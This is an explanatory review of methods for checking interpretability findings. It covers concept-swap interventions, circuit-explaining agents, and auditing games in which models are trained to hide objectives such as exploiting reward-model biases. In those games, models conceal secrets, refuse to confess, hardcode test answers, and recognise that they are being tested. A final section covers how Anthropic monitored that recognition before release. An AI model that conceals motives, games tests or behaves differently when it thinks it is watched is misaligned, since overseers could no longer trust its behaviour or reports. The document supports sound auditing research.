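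In another example, the model completed a couplet with "the coming fight". When the researchers replaced the planned rhyme "fight" with "light", the line ended with "morning light". The word before the rhyme changed too, so the planned rhyme had influenced more than the final word.

Researchers can pick examples that work, so Gurnee and colleagues repeated the swap on 50 questions that require an unstated intermediate fact. They chose each replacement at random from the same category and counted a success when the model's top answer matched the replacement. The swap succeeded in 54 per cent of cases on Claude Haiku 4.5, and in 70 per cent on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

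A failed swap is harder to interpret than a successful one, and it is poor evidence that a concept plays no part. In a further experiment, the researchers applied the same swap, such as France for China, to questions about a country's capital, language and continent. Across countries, months, animals and number words, 76 of 192 swaps produced the right new answer, rising to 101 when the researchers doubled the strength. Most failures came where the lens had shown the original concept only weakly. Number words had the lowest success rate, which could mean that the model handles small numbers in some other way, or that the lens directions for number words don't match the model's own representation of them.

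The researchers also checked whether the lens had found the part of the representation that affects the model's answers. Without using the lens, they estimated a direction for each intermediate concept by averaging activations from prompts that implied it in different ways. They split this direction into a part made of lens directions, which typically accounted for only 10 to 15 per cent of its variance, and the remainder. Swapping the lens part changed the answer in 61 per cent of 90 questions, while swapping the remainder changed it in 28 per cent, so the larger part had less effect. When the researchers held the lens part at its normal value, swapping the remainder changed the answer in only 6 per cent. Most of the remainder's effect therefore came from later layers copying the new concept back into the lens directions.

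### France, Paris and "Frenchness"

A successful swap can have more than one explanation. In *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, Nanda considers the prompt "The capital city of the country that makes champagne is". On Gurnee and colleagues' account, the model works out "France" and uses it to find "Paris". Alternatively, the model might have a general direction for Frenchness. Adding a "capital city" direction to it would give "Paris", and adding a "country" direction would give "France". The model could combine Frenchness and "capital city" in a single step, without using "France" to find "Paris". Swapping "France" for another country would still change the answer, because it would also replace the Frenchness that "Paris" contains.

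Researchers can test the two accounts against each other by swapping the intermediate concept ("France") and, separately, the answer ("Paris") at different layers. If "France" and "Paris" merely share a component, both swaps should work about equally well at the same layers. If the model works in steps, at some layers it should have computed "France" but not yet "Paris", and swapping "France" should work much better there than swapping "Paris".

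On Sonnet 4.5, swapping the intermediate concept took effect a median of about 17 per cent earlier in the model's layers than swapping the answer, and was clearly more effective in the layers between those points. Nanda concludes that the Frenchness account is unlikely. The result also counts against a simpler worry, that the directions for "France" and "Paris" happen to be similar. This test is a good example of validation because the original swap fitted both accounts, and the new measurement could have contradicted the one the researchers preferred.

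Nanda, Blank and Bhatia repeated the main experiments on Qwen 3.6 27B, using their lens for that model, averaged over 25 prompts. Swapping the intermediate concept in multi-step factual questions had a weak effect, and swapping the answer worked better throughout. Nanda suspects that the questions Qwen could answer were too easy and relied on pairs like France and Paris, whose directions are related in the way the rival account describes. He may be right, but he offered this explanation after seeing the result. Until someone tests it with harder questions, the rival account remains possible for Qwen.

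The rest of the replication had mixed results. The findings on multilingual prompts and typing errors replicated. Scores on word associations looked poor, but Nanda counts them as a success because his test accepted only one answer where several were reasonable. The findings on poetry and arithmetic did not replicate, possibly because of experimenter error or because Qwen is a weaker model.

In the original paper, when Opus 4.5 calculated (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the lens ranked 21, then 42, then 49 first at successively later layers. The researchers also patched the model using directions they had estimated without the lens, and the patches took effect at the same depths. An error in the lens alone would not produce that agreement, so the finding is fairly secure for Opus 4.5, regardless of the results in Qwen.

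### Agents that write their own tests

For Nanda's test, somebody had to think of the rival account and work out where its predictions would differ. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* examines whether AI agents can do this work. Its system, HYVE, is given a *circuit* (the set of components that produce a behaviour) and has to explain what each component does. The main benchmark has 84 small models that researchers trained to follow known programs, so the role of each of the 163 components is known.

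One of these models reads a string of letters and calculates, at each position, what fraction of the letters so far are "x". HYVE works through it like this:

1. *Observe.* The agent examines one MLP and finds that the size of its output differs between "x" and other letters.
2. *Hypothesise.* It proposes that the MLP detects "x".
3. *Test.* It plans to copy the MLP's activations from "x" tokens to other tokens and the other way round. If the hypothesis is right, the fractions should change as if the letters themselves had changed. The agent writes the code, runs it and decides whether the result supports the hypothesis.
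4. *Revise.* If the result refutes the hypothesis, the agent proposes another, for up to three rounds.

The results varied with the language model behind the agent. The scores below run from 0 to 1, except those in the last row, where people rated test plans for 17 components from 0 to 2.

| Measure | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Qwen-3-Coder-30B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
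| Type of component, from five options | 0.74 | 0.79 | 0.76 | 0.67 |
| Description of the component | 0.46 | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.25 |
| Description of the whole task | 0.63 | 0.75 | 0.83 | 0.25 |
| Code that ran without errors | 0.52 | 0.93 | 0.80 | 0.62 |
| Soundness of the test plan | 1.71 | 1.24 | 1.41 | 0.71 |

The scores for component type overstate performance, because always choosing the most common type would score 0.44. The descriptions, which are what an auditor would want, were much less accurate.

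The agents found it easier to propose hypotheses than to test them. Hypotheses from GPT-5.4, Claude and Gemini almost always followed from what the agent had observed. One agent, studying a model that detects spam words, proposed that an MLP recognised spam by combining information from earlier words. It then planned to ablate one neuron and check whether performance fell, which would not test whether the MLP combined information. GPT-5.4 designed the best tests, but nearly half of its code failed to run.

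Leaving out the testing stage lowered accuracy on the whole task from 0.83 to 0.69 for Gemini and from 0.75 to 0.65 for Claude, with smaller drops for GPT-5.4 and Qwen. Testing therefore helped, but the agents could have reached most of their correct answers without it. Claude Code, a general programming agent, matched HYVE on a sample of 31 tasks even though it intervened on the model in only 15 of them. In four, it inferred the task from the examples without loading the model. An agent's accuracy therefore doesn't show that it validated its answers. Even HYVE keeps its latest hypothesis as a tentative explanation if all three rounds fail, so a reader needs to know which explanations passed a test.

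HYVE also tested agents on a circuit in Llama-3-8B, an ordinary language model, that adds three numbers. Some of the circuit's ten components seemed to contain the answer but had little effect when researchers intervened on them. Claude explained eight components correctly and two partly. GPT-5.4 got six right, three partly right and one wrong. Gemini, which had written the best descriptions on the small models, got one right and seven wrong, often because it mistook a signal that correlated with the answer for a cause. This is only one circuit, but the result is a reason not to trust an agent on real models just because it did well on artificial ones.

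### How an intervention can mislead

Directions such as those from the J-lens are imprecise, and Nanda expects this to matter more when researchers change activations than when they only read them. Ablating an imprecise direction removes only part of the concept, so the behaviour may survive. Researchers can compensate by steering hard in the opposite direction, but this also alters whatever else the direction encodes. In the Qwen experiment with the "what does this mean" tokens, ablation had little effect, and the researchers had to steer as strongly as they could without making the model incoherent. They counted only coherent answers that stayed on topic, but Nanda still finds it hard to rule out that steering simply damages the model.

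Researchers can check whether an intervention caused general damage by testing the model on tasks that should not change. Gurnee and colleagues removed the ten strongest lens directions at every token, except those for words the model was about to write. At the heaviest setting, accuracy on multi-step questions fell almost to zero, while scores on sentiment classification and multiple-choice questions barely changed. If the intervention had broken the model generally, those scores would have fallen too.

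Interventions can also create activations that no prompt would produce. Setting a component to zero may give later layers an input as abnormal as any they could receive. Bayat Makou and colleagues note that researchers may find a different circuit depending on whether they replace activations with zeros, averages or values from other prompts. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) describes a dispute over a related problem, which is that an intervention may activate a pathway the model does not normally use. Defenders of the disputed method replied that its explanations still let people predict and control the model. That may be enough for an engineer who wants to change a behaviour, but an auditor wants to know why the unmodified model behaved as it did.

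Nanda has a more specific doubt about experiments that judge an intervention by a long written answer. Steering may just change how likely the model is to write a particular word, which then affects the rest of the answer. Auditors have steered released models to make them less likely to recognize tests, and the same doubt applies there.

Backup components can hide a real cause by making up for the component that researchers disable. Researchers can look for a backup by disabling both components, or by holding the later one at its normal value, as Gurnee and colleagues did with the lens directions. Both checks require researchers to know or guess where the backup is.

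### When several explanations pass the same test

Méloux and colleagues checked every circuit in a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each. The network computed XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. They found 85 circuits that gave the correct output without the rest of the network. On average, about 536 interpretations in terms of simple logical operations fitted the activations of each circuit's neurons.

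Causal tests did not show which algorithm a network was using. Méloux and colleagues took two different algorithms for XOR, swapped activations between inputs, and looked for groups of neurons that behaved exactly as each algorithm predicted. Both algorithms passed perfectly, with 159 different ways of matching their steps to neurons. When the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit explanations rose from 38 to 910,000. Training a network on several tasks at once reduced the number, up to about four tasks. The researchers accept that language models may differ, but say that anyone who expects the problem to disappear at larger scales has to show why.

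Bayat Makou and colleagues found a similar problem in five Pythia language models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. The models had to repeat a sequence of tokens, so after A B C D … A B C the correct next token was D. The researchers searched for the circuit that did this with an automatic method that removes connections one by one if patching them has little effect. They ran it separately on common and rare tokens, repeating each search three times, and obtained 75 circuits.

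The circuits for common and rare tokens looked different, as if the model had specialised, but the researchers found no reliable evidence that they computed different things when they tested each circuit on the other kinds of token. In every model above the smallest size, a core shared by most token groups achieved at least 99 per cent of the circuits' performance. Repeated searches on the same kind of token also produced different circuits. To check that their tests could detect real specialisation, the researchers trained small models to follow two rules depending on a cue, and the tests did find a difference in those models.

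An auditor checking whether a model recognizes tests could easily make this mistake. If a search found one circuit for refusals in tests and another for refusals in ordinary use, the auditor might conclude that the model refuses for different reasons in the two settings. The Pythia results show that the difference could come from the search. To check, the auditor would have to run each circuit on the other set of prompts, keeping only the connections the search had selected. Many studies also keep all the other outgoing connections of the selected components, which raised a circuit's apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points in Bayat Makou and colleagues' experiments.

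Several explanations can fit the same model, which matters for some purposes and not for others. Méloux and colleagues suggest that a unique explanation may be unnecessary if the ones available predict the model's behaviour and let people control it. This is reassuring for XOR, because researchers can test all four combinations of inputs. But a language model has far more possible prompts than anyone can test. Two explanations that predict the same behaviour on every tested prompt may predict different behaviour on an untested one, and a safety decision may depend on which is right.

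### Proposed standards

Barez and colleagues propose judging claims about a model's internals on five dimensions. The last column applies them to the claim that a model refused because it recognised a test.

| Dimension | Question | Possible test of the refusal claim |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Attribution faithfulness | Do a method's importance scores match the effects of real interventions? | Compare each component's score with the change in refusals when researchers ablate it |
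| Completeness | How much of the behaviour do the identified components explain? | Count the refusals that the intervention noticeably affects |
| Stability | Does the finding survive changes that should not matter? | Reword the prompts and repeat the analysis with other random settings |
| Causal validity | Are the components necessary, sufficient and specific? | Remove and restore the information about the test, and check unrelated behaviour |
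| Human interpretability | Does the explanation help people? | Ask people to predict refusals on new prompts, with and without the explanation |

They recommend choosing the behaviour and the criteria for success before the analysis, comparing the results with baselines such as random directions, and reporting all five dimensions along with the failures. They acknowledge that the thresholds may be arbitrary and that running every test may require too many resources.

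By these standards, the J-lens swaps do well on causal validity and reasonably on completeness, with a success rate of up to 70 per cent. Their stability is mixed, since they worked on three Claude models but only partly on Qwen. However, none of the framework's five dimensions directly requires researchers to name a rival explanation and show that it would have failed the same tests. The Frenchness account could have passed tests of necessity and sufficiency, and researchers needed a separate experiment to find evidence against it.

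### From the tested prompts to other situations

A well-controlled intervention can validate a causal claim about the inputs on which researchers ran it. Extending the claim to other situations is risky, because a model can carry the same information in two tasks and use it in only one. Gurnee and colleagues showed Sonnet 4.5 a passage in Spanish and swapped "Spanish" for "French" in its activations. When they asked what language the passage was in, the model answered French. When they asked for a famous author in that language, it named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But when they asked it to continue the passage, it kept writing fluent Spanish, and it could still spot a French sentence they had inserted. The lens they used to read the activations returned "Spanish" about equally often in all of these tasks. Across eight passages, the swap changed nearly every answer that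 required naming or reasoning about the language and hardly affected the other tasks. Researchers who had tested only the questions would have wrongly expected the swap to change the language in which the model continued the passage.

Likewise, an intervention could show that recognizing a test contributed to the model's refusals of nerve-agent requests in an evaluation, but not that the model would help a real user make a nerve agent. The real user's request might also look like a test, or something else in the conversation might make the model refuse. Editing an activation doesn't reproduce a real conversation, which differs from an evaluation in many ways at once.

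The opposite conclusion, that a model is safe because the intervention left its refusals unchanged, needs even more support. Barez and colleagues estimate that a circuit typically explains 60 to 80 per cent of the variation in a behaviour, and say that components outside it may handle unusual cases. Bayat Makou and colleagues cite a study in which a well-known circuit failed systematically on some kinds of harmless input. Evaluators can strengthen the evidence by repeating the intervention on varied, realistic prompts and comparing its predictions with the model's behaviour when its activations are unedited.

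## Tests on models whose hidden behaviour is known

A successful intervention can show what caused a model's answers on the tested prompts, but not how often an interpretability tool misleads its users. Measuring that rate requires many cases with known answers. Karvonen and colleagues created such cases by editing prompts, which works only for causes that an edit can add or remove. Editing a prompt cannot establish whether a model has a hidden objective, so researchers instead train a behaviour into a model and test whether someone else can find it.

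In an auditing game, one team plants a behaviour in a model. Researchers call such models *model organisms*, after the flies and mice that biologists study in place of people. An auditor, either a person or an AI agent, investigates the model without knowing what the behaviour is and writes down a conclusion. A judge who knows the answer marks it. The researchers then repeat the game with an added tool. If auditors succeed in 30 of 100 games without the tool and 45 of 100 with it, the tool raises the success rate by 15 percentage points.

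The rules of a test determine what an auditor's success shows. If an auditor may submit ten guesses and one is right, the auditor has generated the right hypothesis but has not picked it out from the other nine. Success shows both when the auditor must name one cause and support it with evidence.

### A model with a hidden objective

The best-known game uses a variant of Claude Haiku 3.5 that Marks and colleagues introduced in 2025. The model has odd habits because its hidden objective is to exploit known errors in reward models, which score a chatbot's answers during training. An auditor wins by discovering this objective. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe how the model acquired it. The model first trained on synthetic documents about an invented Oxford study, which reported that reward models share 52 biases, such as scoring recipes higher if they include chocolate and answers lower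 if they advise seeing a doctor. Further training taught the model to act on 47 of the biases and to conceal why.

According to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026), Marks and colleagues gave the model to four teams of people, and three found the objective. The teams used several techniques, and *The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues, 2026) mentions that one was inspecting active SAE features. But Fraser-Taliente and colleagues say that success in the earlier work depended crucially on access to the training data.

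A later version of the game, by Bricken and colleagues, replaced the people with AI agents so that researchers could repeat it. The agents could win with an SAE trained on the same data as the model, but failed with an SAE whose training data lacked the invented documents. The first SAE may therefore have been little more than a complicated way to search for those documents. This is a serious limitation because the data that gives a real model a bad motive may be extremely rare, or no specific data may be responsible.

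Fraser-Taliente and colleagues designed their own benchmark around this problem. They trained an NLA and an SAE on generic text only. Their auditor was a Claude Sonnet 4.6 agent, chosen because it did not know about the original game. It could talk to the audited model and, depending on the condition, use the NLA, use the SAE or search the training data. The auditor won only if its report established that the audited model knew of the biases as a documented phenomenon.

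Anthropic reports that, without access to the training data, agents won 12 to 15 per cent of the time with an NLA and less than 3 per cent without one, even when they had other interpretability tools. In a typical win, the agent got the model to put chocolate in a recipe, ran the NLA across the answer, and found descriptions of this as a case of "known reward model biases".

The NLA still raised the success rate when agents could search all of the training data. It gave no benefit when they could search only the pretraining text, which came from the first stage of training and included the invented documents. Agents did better with only this text than with all of the data. When they had everything, they mostly searched the later stages, where they expected to find the source of bad behaviour. With only the pretraining text, they searched for "reward model" and found the Oxford study almost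 at once. The SAE did not reliably help in any condition. Its features picked out single habits, such as chocolate in recipes, but not the idea that connected them.

The NLA result is good evidence that descriptions of activations can lead an auditor to a hidden motive, although at least 85 per cent of the audits without training data failed. The result also depended on the choice of layer. Earlier research had located a feature for reward-model bias just before the middle of the model, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained their NLA there. Descriptions from NLAs trained two-thirds of the way through mentioned individual biases but never reward models. An auditor of an unfamiliar model would not know in advance which layer to read.

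It is also unclear whether the winning phrases came from the activations. The verbalizer started as a copy of the planted model, so its own weights contained knowledge of the Oxford study. It might have read only "chocolate in a recipe" from an activation and supplied the rest from memory, as the describing models did in Li and colleagues' experiments. An auditor who just wants to learn the secret may not mind, since a copy of the suspect model is available in a real audit too. But phrases supplied from memory are weaker evidence that the model was representing its motive when it wrote the recipe.

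### Models that keep a secret

Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, studied a narrower task, in which the auditor has to guess one fact that a model uses but denies knowing. They trained three kinds of model:

- *Taboo* models are like the one on which Karvonen and colleagues demonstrated activation oracles, with secret words such as "gold".
- *Side-constraint* models receive an extra instruction in Base64, a code that turns text into a string of letters and digits. They obey the instruction, for example by replying in Polish, but won't reveal it.
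- *User-gender* models give advice suited to a woman, or to a man, while denying that they know the user's gender.

The auditor was a smaller language model that was told what kind of secret to look for. It received one exchange with the secret-keeping model, with or without a tool's output. It had one guess if the secret was a word or a gender, and five if it was an instruction.

On ordinary questions, both the logit lens and SAEs significantly raised the auditor's success in most settings. As a control, Cywiński and colleagues extracted the same kind of information from the original models, before the secret-keeping training. This information didn't help the auditor and sometimes misled it, except with Base64, some of which the original model could already decode. This shows that the useful information came from what the training had changed, not from what the tools generally reveal about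 a question.

When the prompt asked for the secret outright, the best methods did not read activations. One was *prefilling*, in which the auditor writes the opening words of the model's answer, such as "My secret is:", and lets the model continue. Prefilling and a variant in which the model writes the user's next message succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time on the side-constraint and user-gender models. Tools that read activations helped less. Cywiński and colleagues explain that a model can refuse a direct question without using its secret, so the activations may not contain it. An auditor using these tools therefore still has to find a question that makes the model use the secret.

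### AuditBench and the gap between a tool and its user

Sheshadri and colleagues built AuditBench to compare tools over a wider range of cases. It consists of 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 planted behaviours, such as flattery, a hidden preference for Russia's geopolitical interests, or inventing citations about AI safety. The researchers planted each behaviour in two ways, by training the model either on conversations that demonstrated it or on documents that described it. They then trained the models not to confess, using either *supervised fine-tuning*, in which a model learns to imitate example answers, or KTO, which also uses confessions as examples of what to avoid. The models trained with KTO confessed less often.

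The auditor was an agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5. It listed ten possible behaviours at the end of each investigation and succeeded if any of them was right. It succeeded 35.5 per cent of the time with ordinary conversation alone. The three best tools used only text. In each, a second language model wrote a large batch of varied prompts and collected replies from the model with the planted behaviour. The most successful tool had that model continue plain text outside the chat format, which raised the agent's success rate to 58.0 per cent.

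The five tools that read or changed activations were the logit lens, SAEs, activation oracles and two kinds of steering. Their average effect depended on how the researchers had trained the model:

| Behaviour planted with | Trained not to confess with | Average change in success, in percentage points |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Documents | SFT | +6.7 |
| Conversations | SFT | less than 1 |
| Documents | KTO | −3.5 |
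| Conversations | KTO | −3.8 |

A tool could make a large difference in individual cases. One planted behaviour was scepticism about AI regulation that appeared only when the conversation turned to specific laws. On the version with documents and SFT, the agent found it in 1 of 16 runs by conversation, 8 of 16 with an SAE and 14 of 16 with an activation oracle. Two of the text-based tools did slightly better, at 15 of 16. The SAE returned features about AI governance and criticism of government, which gave the agent the idea to ask about AI policy, and it confirmed the bias through ordinary questions. Defenders of "generation only" recommend using tools in this way.

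Sheshadri and colleagues also tested each tool without the investigating agent. In one test, a language model saw all the tool's outputs and made ten guesses. In another, a judge that knew the planted behaviour decided whether single outputs were strong evidence for it. Some tools did well on these tests but did not improve the agent's success, which the researchers call the *tool-to-agent gap*. They offer three explanations:

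- *Agents neglect useful tools.* When agents had a basic tool for continuing plain text, they never used it in two-thirds of runs.
- *Noisy tools distract them.* Steering a model towards honesty often made it admit to faults it did not have, and the agents pursued these false leads. Success with this tool fell to 22.3 per cent.
- *Evidence is hard to turn into the right hypothesis.* One model cheated on programming tasks by writing the expected test answers straight into its code. The SAE returned a feature for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, but agents went on to ask general questions about puzzles and coding.

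Sheshadri and colleagues conclude from the last of these that checking evidence against a hypothesis is easy and generating the right hypothesis is hard. Karvonen and colleagues came close to the opposite conclusion, but their guessing test started from behaviours that people had already noticed, whereas an auditor in AuditBench has to find the behaviour first. Checking may also have looked easy in AuditBench because the judge already knew the answer. The auditor of a released model has to decide what a feature about programming problems means without knowing the answer.

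### Why the games may be too easy

Planting a behaviour usually involves *narrow fine-tuning*, which is further training of a finished model on material about one subject. This can leave marks that have little to do with how the behaviour works. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, ran 10,000 ordinary texts through a model before and after such training. They took the activations at layer $\ell$ and token position $j$, for the first five tokens of each text, and subtracted one from the other:

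$$\delta_{\ell,j} = h^{\text{fine-tuned}}_{\ell,j} - h^{\text{original}}_{\ell,j}$$

Minder and colleagues then averaged the differences at each position. The average often revealed the model's special subject even when the text was unrelated to it, which suggests that the training had affected more than how the model handled that subject. One model had acquired a love of cats by training only on sequences of numbers. When they translated its average difference into words, the list included "cat", "tiger" and "kitty". When they added the average difference to the model's activations during a request for a joke about a barista and a physicist, the answer included "a cozy cat coffee".

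Minder and colleagues found such traces in 33 models with planted behaviours, ranging from 1 to 32 billion parameters. An agent that could see the traces identified the general purpose of the training more than twice as well as agents that could only talk to the models, and its specific details more than 30 times as well. The researchers suspect that the traces come from overfitting, in which the model learns to represent one subject whatever the input because every training example shares that subject. Removing the average difference made the models worse on their fine-tuning data and better on unrelated text, as this explanation predicts.

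An auditor can therefore win a game by looking for a concept that the prompt does not explain. If a model's activations strongly represent submarines while it discusses tax law, someone has probably trained it on submarines. The auditor does not need to understand when or why the model mentions them. This shortcut may help little with a behaviour that arose from the model's ordinary training on millions of texts on many subjects.

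In the first draft of their study, Cywiński and colleagues trained the Taboo models only on the secret word, which biased the models' activations and made tools that read activations perform unrealistically well. For the final version, they added ten times as many unrelated conversations to the training data. All their methods were then largely ineffective when the prompt asked these models for the word directly.

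### The same behaviour, trained in differently

Szablewski and colleagues tested how much a tool's success depends on the way researchers plant a behaviour. They used three harmless behaviours: believing false facts about baking cakes, preferring Italian food, and mentioning submarines in military contexts. They trained each behaviour into two small models of about a billion parameters, using seven methods, and adjusted the training so that versions with the same behaviour showed it about equally often. A tool that detected the behaviour itself should then have done about equally well on all of those versions.

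The results varied widely. Most of the methods fine-tuned a finished model. In the more realistic *integrated* method, the researchers changed part of the data from the model's original training with direct preference optimisation (DPO), in which a model learns from pairs of better and worse answers. They also made 96 further models by *distillation*, in which a fresh "student" model learns from the answers of a planted "teacher". The table shows how often an investigator recovered the behaviour from an activation oracle's answers:

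| How the model acquired the behaviour | Average success |
| --- | --- |
| Direct training, all methods | 41.1% |
| Direct training, integrated method only | 10.8% |
| Student of a teacher trained on conversations | 28.9% |
| Student of a teacher trained on documents | 21.7% |
| Student of a teacher trained with DPO | 5.6% |

Students may be harder to interpret because they are trained only on answers in the teacher's usual style, never on the teacher's artificial training data. No ranking of the other methods held across all three behaviours, both models and every tool. Changing only the source of the data for the submarine behaviour also changed the scores, but shuffling its order made little difference. The variation therefore comes mostly from the researchers' choices rather than from chance in training.

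Minder and colleagues found that mixing in unrelated data removed most of the traces. Szablewski and colleagues tried this with equal amounts of relevant and unrelated data, and used activation oracles to compare eight pairs of models. Success fell substantially in two pairs, rose substantially in two and hardly changed in four, so diluting the data does not reliably make a game harder.

The low scores need careful interpretation because Szablewski and colleagues collected the activations for the oracle on prompts unrelated to the behaviour, where a model with a natural preference for Italian food might not represent food at all. The oracle may have failed on the distilled models because the give-away trace was missing, and the test doesn't show whether the oracle could detect the preference while the model was recommending a restaurant. The models were also very small. Whatever the reason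 for the failure, success on one planted model is little evidence of success on another that behaves the same.

The tools usually did best when researchers could compare the original model with the one that had the planted behaviour, as Minder and colleagues did. But an auditor of a newly developed model often has no earlier version that differs only in the suspected behaviour.

### From planted to natural behaviour

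Using these games to support a tool for real audits takes an argument with four premises:

1. Auditors find more planted behaviours with the tool than without it.
2. They do so because the tool's output reflects the behaviour, and not a side effect of planting it.
3. Natural behaviours show up in activations in much the same way as planted ones.
4. Auditors of a real model would recognise a correct output and follow it up.

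Researchers can test most of this in auditing games. The NLA benchmark supports the claim that auditors succeed more often with a tool, though only for one tool and one model, and AuditBench shows that the benefit can disappear under a different training method. Researchers can check for side effects with control experiments, and the tool-to-agent gap measures how well auditors use a tool's output.

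The assumption that natural behaviours resemble planted ones is the weakest, because no game can test it. The indirect evidence is discouraging. Signs in the activations differ even between models with similar planted behaviours, and Karvonen and colleagues found that none of three tools helped to predict the causes of natural behaviours. Cywiński and colleagues think secrets that arise more organically may be spread more widely through a model and harder to extract.

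The games can be defended on the same grounds as CHIVE. Nobody can look up whether a released model has a hidden objective, so researchers can measure a tool's errors only on cases with known answers. The games can also reveal when a tool fails. AuditBench showed that steering a model towards honesty hindered an auditor, though it would have been reasonable to expect it to help. These are good reasons to run the games, but they do not justify assuming that a tool will succeed as often in a real audit as it does in a game.

 

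Most games also measure only one kind of error. Every model in AuditBench has a planted behaviour, so the benchmark measures how often auditors miss one but not how often they would report one in a model that has none. Nine of an agent's ten guesses can be wrong without lowering its score. The benchmark would test validation as well as generation if it included models without a planted behaviour and required one conclusion with a stated confidence.

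### Making planted behaviours more realistic

Szablewski and colleagues recommend testing each tool on models whose hidden behaviours were planted by a range of methods, including distillation from teachers trained with DPO, which takes few resources and produces hard test cases. They also want researchers to match how strongly the compared models show the behaviour and to report those measurements.

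Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) add in *How to train your model organism* that a model with a planted behaviour should otherwise resemble the model it came from. It should keep its knowledge and its ability to hold a conversation, and neither its written reasoning nor its activations should reveal that the behaviour was planted. Many published models fail this standard. Models in one group were trained so narrowly on yes-or-no answers about buying cars that one of them gave no reasons when asked to explain a decision. Such damage makes ordinary questioning look less effective than it would be on a working model, and so makes competing tools look better.

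Wang and colleagues planted three biases in a medical question-answering model, such as recommending low doses for Asian patients. Training with DPO preserved more of the model's medical knowledge than supervised fine-tuning did. They then moved the planted model part of the way back towards the original by averaging the two sets of weights:

$$W = (1-q)\,W_{\text{original}} + q\,W_{\text{planted}}$$

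Setting $q = 1$ leaves the planted model unchanged, and setting $q = 0$ restores the original. In one model with an age bias, lowering $q$ to 0.8 left the bias as strong as before, while medical accuracy and the naturalness of the written reasoning moved back towards the original model's levels. At 0.6 and below, the bias was too weak to use. Wang and colleagues advise against routinely mixing in ordinary conversations, because this made the model's written reasoning less natural in all six of their comparisons.

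More realistic models were not always harder to audit. Models with the racial bias showed more signs of it in the Jacobian lens if they had kept more medical knowledge, while models with a gender bias showed fewer signs if they had kept more conversational ability. These are correlations, and closeness to the original model is only a stand-in for realism, since a natural behaviour would have developed along with the rest of the model. But they are evidence against treating every auditing-game score as an upper limit on a tool's performance in a real audit.

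## Checking tool findings in audits of released models

When a company tests a model before release, it has no deliberately planted behavior to check a tool's findings against. Anthropic describes using interpretability tools at this stage in its system cards, the test reports it publishes with new models. Much of this work concerns models recognizing that they are being tested, which can make good results misleading.

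Anthropic's 2025 *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* describes what the company believes was the first audit of a leading model's internals before release. Two observations led the researchers to investigate whether the model recognised tests. As training went on, the model remarked more often that it was being tested, and it rarely did anything harmful when it made such remarks. The researchers also used an SAE to compare an early version of the model with the final one. On prompts that tempt a model into misconduct, features labelled "fake or suspicious content" and "machine-generated text" were among the ten that had strengthened most. This was true even on a set where they measured features only on the prompts, so the features weren't just responding to the model's own remarks about tests.

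By 2026 the process was much larger. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, probes scored every transcript during most of the last phase of training. A Claude model sorted the highest-scoring transcripts, and people read the most worrying ones. Another Claude model then applied an NLA to suspicious transcripts and looked for places where the NLA's descriptions contradicted the audited model's stated reasoning.

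### Measuring recognition that a model does not mention

Anthropic reports that on 26 per cent of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a public coding benchmark, NLA descriptions showed signs that Claude Opus 4.6 recognised it was being tested. The figure was 16 per cent on a test of whether the model takes destructive actions while coding, such as deleting important files, although the model never mentioned a test there. It was below 1 per cent on real claude.ai conversations from users who had agreed to share their data for training.

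To classify a transcript, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues picked 50 random tokens from the model's responses, excluding tool calls, and ran the NLA on each. A language model then judged whether each description referred to a test, and a single positive was enough to count the whole transcript as showing recognition. The difficult part was separating these descriptions from those that only describe the task. "Consistent with swebench task format" counted as recognition, but "methodically analyzing Django/sentry code" did not. Two of the researchers graded 186 descriptions by hand and agreed with the judge on 97 per cent. This shows that the judge's labels closely match the researchers', but not that the descriptions are true.

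Counting a transcript on the strength of one description in 50 makes the measure sensitive to rare errors. If the NLA wrongly mentions a test for a fraction $p$ of tokens, and the errors are unrelated, the chance of wrongly counting a transcript is

$$1-(1-p)^{50}$$

An error rate of 0.5 per cent per token would be enough to flag 22 per cent of transcripts. The low flag rate on claude.ai implies a much lower error rate on ordinary conversations, no more than about 0.02 per cent, but errors could be more common on benchmark problems. The verbalizer began as a copy of Opus 4.6, so it may associate Django bugs with SWE-bench and add the name even when an activation contains only "bug in the Django library".

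Other comparisons partly address this. The method flagged 2 of 50 transcripts from Anthropic's own use of Claude Code, its programming tool. Both were conversations about designing evaluations, so the measure can respond to tests as a topic. The researchers also included real traffic that Anthropic had flagged as harmful or as attempts to get round the model's rules, which helps to separate "this is a test" from "this is harmful". Measured recognition was low but not zero on the real-use comparisons, and it fell when the researchers rewrote test prompts to be more realistic. These results support the claim that activations differ between test-like situations and others, though Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can observe the model's true belief.

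For Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic read only the colon after the word "Assistant" at the start of each model turn, where the model often stores information about its upcoming answer. For Mythos 5, Anthropic sampled 300 tokens and used the percentage that showed recognition of a test. These methods differ too much for the rates below to show whether one model recognises tests more often than another.

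| Model and material | Counted by | Signs of recognition |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Opus 4.6, SWE-bench Verified | Problem | 26% |
| Opus 4.6, destructive-coding test | Transcript | 16% |
| Opus 4.6, claude.ai conversations | Transcript | Under 1% |
| Opus 4.6, internal Claude Code use | Transcript | 4% |
| Mythos Preview, automated audits | Turn | 7.6%, plus 9.4% unclear |
| Mythos Preview, internal Claude Code use | Turn | About 0.3% |

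These rates do not show that recognition affected behaviour. Mythos Preview had particularly high rates of unspoken recognition in some audit scenarios, such as those about shutting the model down, but Anthropic saw no obvious difference in its safety scores there.

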